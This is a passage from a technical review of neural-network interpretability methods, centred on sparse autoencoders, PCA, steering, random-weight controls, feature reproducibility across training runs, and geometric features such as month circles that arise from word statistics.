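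This may explain why SAEs trained from different random starts often learn different entries, because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. It may also explain why steering with one entry often works poorly, because moving far along a single direction takes the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that when they steered between the average activations for different values of a concept such as temperature, the model's descriptions changed gradually.

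Bhalla and colleagues also tried to put the pieces of each curve back together. Entries for different parts of a curve may not point in similar directions, so clustering by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss them. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, from physics, to estimate how much one entry being active raises or lowers the chance that another is, after allowing for all the other entries. Pieces of the same curve may be active together, or they may systematically exclude one another.

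This method separated colours, days and temperature better than similarity of direction did, although the test used only three entries per concept. It also found an unexpected group of entries that tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such regrouping an unreliable workaround, because some entries respond to a mixture of concepts.

### Discrete states in a model of 3D shapes

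Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* that a network for reconstructing 3D objects represents position discretely, even though position in space is continuous. They trained an SAE with 512 entries on the model's activations for 53,000 objects. Most of the entries responded to points within certain bands along one axis, although three coordinates would be enough to give a point's position.

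Removing one of these entries made parts of the object disappear and reappear elsewhere rather than slide through the positions in between. Replacing an entry for one band with an entry for another moved parts of the object to the new band without changing their shape. The entries therefore affect position, although the rest of the activation presumably stores the finer detail.

Miao and colleagues also removed entries gradually, in steps of 5 percent, in 848,000 tests. The reconstruction error usually rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This S-shape was sharper for entries with a larger effect. They interpret the S-shape as a switch between two states, and suggest that training favours such states because a feature is trained most by the examples in which it is strongly active.

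The bands are weak evidence for this, because an SAE can itself divide a continuous variable into ranges, as it did with the character count. The S-shaped curves are better evidence, but they show only that the later part of the network responds in steps, much as a language model does at the edge of a plateau. The network could still store position continuously. To test that, researchers would need to check the original activations, without an SAE, for gaps between the bands.

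### Grammar and word meaning

A network may use different kinds of code for different things. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) argues that language models combine near-discrete and graded codes because language itself has both. For example, English grammar requires either "is" or "are" in most sentences, with nothing in between. The difference between "fast" and "swift" is a matter of degree, and no firm rule determines which to use.

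The same parts of a neural network can produce both graded and nearly discrete behaviour. Boleda's example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Near zero, its output changes gradually, so inputs of −0.5 and 0.5 give 0.38 and 0.62. Further from zero, it acts almost like a switch, since every input above 5 gives more than 0.99. Training can therefore make a unit graded or nearly binary by changing the size of its inputs.

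Most of Boleda's evidence concerns grammar. In an older translation network, changing a single neuron turned a French verb from the past tense to the present, and changing another turned a Spanish phrase from feminine to masculine. In BERT, one attention head linked the word "its" to the noun it belonged to, even with several words in between. In Gemma 2B, the same set of components made verbs agree with their subjects in both English and Spanish.

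However, Boleda calls behaviour near-discrete when a small part of the network has a causal role in handling one interpretable piece of linguistic information. Both a neuron that tracked temperature by degrees and one that switched between singular and plural would meet this definition. The examples therefore show that some grammatical properties have identifiable units, but not that those units have separate states. Testing for separate states would mean setting the tense neuron to intermediate values and checking whether the translation changes gradually or abruptly, as Gupta and colleagues did for the days of the week.

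## Whether the features belong to the network or to its data

Knowing the exact shape of a network's activations is not enough to tell whether the network uses that shape. Activations reflect the data as well as the network, and PCA, clustering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually work from the activations of one layer alone. The Apollo researchers therefore distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe the activations, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computation. One could define the first more precisely as the features that give the shortest description of the activations in bits, and the second as those that give the simplest diagram of which quantities in the network affect which others.

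### The argument from unused structure

The Apollo argument has three premises. Patterns among the inputs can survive in the activations, because an activation is a mathematical transformation of an input. Real data contain far more patterns than a network of limited size can learn to use, and the activations of one layer carry no information about what later layers do with them. A method that works only from those activations therefore cannot tell a pattern the network uses from one that is present but unused.

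The researchers' example is a network that takes in two numbers, x and y. The inputs all happen to lie on a complicated curve, but the network does not use the relationship between x and y. Suppose, for a simpler example, that the network outputs x + y and every input satisfies y = x², as (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) do. If a layer stores x and y as its two coordinates, its activations lie on a parabola. K-means would cut the parabola into segments, and an SAE might learn an entry for each stretch of it. But nothing in the network's weights depends on the curve, so the network would also add 3 and 5 correctly, although (3, 5) is not on the parabola.

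Training a dictionary on several layers at once does not remove the problem. If the next layer only rotates the plane, it rotates the parabola too, and the curve appears in both layers.

A method can also misidentify the features when the network does use the curve. Suppose a curve winds through ten dimensions, and later layers approximate it with 100 directions, spaced closely where small differences matter to the output and widely elsewhere. An SAE with 500 entries would place its entries wherever they best reduce its training loss. Both sets describe the curve well, but the SAE's entries do not match the directions the later layers use.

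These premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that activation-based methods can fail, not how often they do. There is some reason for optimism, because training does little to make a network with limited capacity preserve information that does not improve its output.

### What steering can settle

If changing an activation along a proposed feature changes the output as expected, the network seems to use that feature. The Apollo researchers accept that this intervention gives some evidence, but they doubt that it can distinguish the network's own feature from a nearby direction.

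Suppose the network reads a feature along direction u, and a researcher has found a direction v with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to u. Moving an activation 1 unit along v moves it 0.8 units along u, so steering with v works almost as well as steering with u. It also moves the activation 0.6 units at right angles to u, which may have no visible effect.

The parabola passes a simple steering test too. Moving an activation along the curve from (1, 1) to (3, 9) changes the output from 2 to 12, as if the network used the position on the curve. A better test moves the activation off the curve, to (1, 9) for example. If the output is 10, the network is still adding the two coordinates, and its computation doesn't depend on the curve.

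Steering is therefore better at ruling features out than at identifying the right ones. But one critic of the Apollo argument pointed out that reliable tests of this kind would let researchers compare and improve methods of finding features, even if no single test could confirm a feature.

### Features in untrained transformers

If a feature was present before training, the network did not learn it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a control, the researchers gave the trained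 model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had the same vector twice.

They scored interpretability with a test like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, except that the language model only had to judge whether marked tokens had activated an entry. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer, so the scores can sometimes separate the two.

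Random weights leave much of the structure of text intact, because a word still has the same embedding wherever it occurs. Heap and colleagues also show why a random layer can preserve sparse features. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many sparse features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The layer changes the directions but not the strengths in z, so an SAE may find the same features after the layer as before it. Random networks may also create sparsity themselves. When the researchers passed unstructured noise through a small random MLP, SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were built from sparse features. The experiments do not show which effect matters more in transformers.

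SAE entries in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. For example, one entry at layer 28 of a random model responded to the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Only the trained models had entries that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. An entry or cluster for a single word is therefore weak evidence of learning, while one for a theme that appears in many different words is stronger.

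### How close random dictionaries come

Another control randomises the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations whose features they knew. Each activation was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The researchers gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

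When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and TopK recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active entries across a batch instead of the number for each activation, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 features, yet it still explained about 67 percent of the variance. Explained variance therefore cannot establish whether a dictionary contains the right features. Recovering them is still possible, since TopK did so in the easier case of equally common features.

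The researchers then studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary SAEs with 73,728 dictionary entries to three partly random versions. In the frozen-decoder version, they kept the dictionary's directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. In the soft-frozen version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. In the frozen-encoder version, they fixed the encoder's random weights and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

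The table shows results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the SAE entry most closely related to a concept; guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing SAE entries can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

| SAE version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
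|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report interpretability scores of 0.87 for the random baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any given concept by chance, and the probing test uses labelled examples to pick them out.

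Fully training an SAE still had benefits. Across 30 comparisons in two models, the fully trained SAEs always explained significantly more variance than the baselines, and they were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. No single baseline came close to them on every measure. The frozen decoder did best on probing but much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite.

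The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can raise its cosine similarity with that feature to about 0.6, when chance would typically give about 0.02. A stricter version, with a minimum cosine of 0.95, is more convincing because it allows a perpendicular component of only 0.31 and still scored 0.681 on editing and 0.637 on probing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

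### Which features return when training is repeated

If a network has one definite list of features and SAEs recover it, SAEs with different random starting weights should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. A pair counted as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

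By this standard, two SAEs of 32,768 entries on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, the figure was 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so any single SAE misses interpretable features that another run would find. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete and universal list of features.

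Different runs might describe the same part of activation space in different ways, so the disagreement does not show that the missing features are accidents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. About 52 percent of the entries were stable, meaning they had a close match in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, with a close match in at most 5 percent.

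The unstable entries mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their lower frequency. Unstable entries often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable entries more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broad topics.

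The unstable entries rarely recurred individually, but they occupied similar subspaces in every run. The main directions of one SAE's subspace approximated the unstable entries of another well. The effective number of dimensions of these subspaces was 59 to 65 percent of that of the whole space (compared with about 80 percent for stable entries). Some overlap is unsurprising, because even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of a typical vector's squared length.

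Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how SAEs can find different features in the same subspace. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time, because different SAEs divided the plane differently. This could explain the unstable entries in GPT-2, though the researchers do not claim it explains all of them.

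This matters for PCA because it identifies subspaces more reliably than individual directions. Two components with nearly equal eigenvalues can rotate, but the plane they span stays almost fixed as long as the next eigenvalue is clearly smaller. PCA's failure to separate the features within a plane is less of a disadvantage if SAEs cannot separate them consistently either. However, PCA might not find the subspace of the unstable entries, because these entries account for little of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues found it by decomposing the SAE's directions, not the activations.

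More data makes features more reproducible, but only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its features strictly matched, compared with 29 percent for an SAE trained on 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will eventually agree if several conditions hold. One is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, in any order, which is in doubt when several descriptions fit equally well. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8 percent of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

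Reproducibility can also distinguish trained networks from random ones when interpretability scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, few of the entries were stable, although their descriptions could still score well. But reproducibility does not prove that a network uses a feature, since PCA would find the same parabola every time in the network that adds x and y.

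### Circles that come from word statistics

The circles described in the previous section can arise from patterns in text alone. Prieto and colleagues split Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. They ran PCA on the twelve columns for the months, without a neural network. The first two components placed the months in a circle in calendar order because January, for example, occurs more often with December and February than with August.

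Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. Word-embedding models learn a vector for each word, and the dot product of two vectors approximates a score for how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose the scores for the four seasons depend only on how far apart they are in the year:

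| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

PCA can work from this table because the eigenvectors of a table of dot products give the words' coordinates along the principal components. The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) is the same for every season, so centring removes it. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with an eigenvalue of 2, and the last eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0. Spring is therefore at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the scores determine the plane of the circle but not which directions in it should be the axes.

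Karkada and colleagues prove in general that for words evenly spaced on a cycle, the principal components are pairs of sine and cosine waves. If the association between words fades exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years, slower waves have more variance, so words on a cycle form a circle in the first two components. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. Places form a map because nearby places tend to appear in the same texts. The predicted shapes closely match those in word embeddings and large language models.

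The month embeddings still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers removed all the scores between months from their Wikipedia table, so the circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and enough such words can place the months in order, so a pattern may remain after only its most obvious source is removed.

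Training produced this kind of circle, so in that sense the network learned it, but it may have done so without needing to calculate with dates. The circles in modular addition and the map in the city network need another explanation, because each pair of inputs appeared only once in those experiments and so left no patterns of co-occurrence to copy. Prieto and colleagues suggest using this difference as a test. If a shape matches how often the features occur together, the data may explain it, and if it doesn't, the task probably does.

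The same data can also produce different geometry in networks of different sizes. When Prieto and colleagues gave their small autoencoder more dimensions, the representations of the months became closer to perpendicular and no longer formed a circle, while those of the Roman numerals kept an ordered shape.

### A model with a circle that adds in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model represents months and days in circles, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around the circle of months.

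They used distributed alignment search to find small subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. The calculation takes place in the MLP at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Replacing the starting month with one from another question just before this MLP changed the answer as expected over 95 percent of the time. Doing so just after the MLP worked about 80 percentage points less often, while replacing the answer there worked almost every time. Yet they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

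To find out what the model had calculated, the researchers copied the contents of the answer subspace between different kinds of question. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model output "February". Across such tests, copying produced the expected month about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it output 14, or sometimes 114. The expected sum, with or without the extra 100, appeared in over 60 percent of cases, and the model never output a month.

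The copied information also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. This is strong evidence that the model had calculated an ordinary sum rather than a position in the year. When it answered a question about months incorrectly, it had often calculated the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

The circles used in the addition represent numbers. The model stores the sum using sine and cosine waves that repeat at intervals including 2, 5 and 10, but not 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP at layer 18, that help add months, days, hours and plain numbers. Changing the stored waves shifted the answers towards the intended ones, though the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than usual.

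These results are compatible with the earlier finding by Engels and colleagues that changing a day's position on the circle changes a model's answer. The position identifies the starting day, which the model needs whether it moves around the circle or converts the day to a number. Their intervention showed that the circle affects the answer, but not that the model calculates by moving around it. Other models may do the calculation differently.

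### Checks for components and clusters

Before attributing a principal component or a cluster to a network, a researcher can repeat the analysis on the same network with random weights. These weights should have the same spread as the trained ones, as in the experiments by Heap and colleagues. If the pattern is just as strong, training did not create it. This check is especially important for clusters that contain a single word.

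Shuffling the data tests whether a pattern depends on which values occur together. In the network that adds x and y, pairing each x with a y from another input destroys the parabola, but the network still adds correctly. For PCA, one can also shuffle each column of the activation table separately, which preserves the variance of every coordinate but removes nearly all the covariance. A component that explains no more variance than the corresponding component of the shuffled table is probably noise. Almost any relationship between columns is enough for a component to pass this test. Shuffling cannot show whether a trained network copied a pattern from its training text, because the pattern is already in the weights. Testing that requires retraining the network on altered text.

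PCA gives the same result every time on the same table, so repeating it is informative only with new text or, better, with a network trained from a different random start. The comparison should be between subspaces as well as individual components. If the columns of U and V are two sets of k perpendicular directions of length 1, their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖²/k,

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in d dimensions. If two components rotate by 38 degrees within their plane, each has a cosine similarity of only 0.79 with its earlier version, but the overlap is still 1. Separately trained networks have different coordinates, so there one has to compare how the components arrange the same inputs, as Lu and colleagues did with roles. For clusters, one can check whether two activations that share a cluster in one run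 also share one in the next.

The last check is an intervention, ideally one for which competing explanations predict different results. Feucht and colleagues could rule out a calculation on the circle of months because the sums 9 and 21 correspond to the same month. The intervention should also have a larger effect than a change of the same size in a random direction. Even then, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the one the network uses could pass all four checks.
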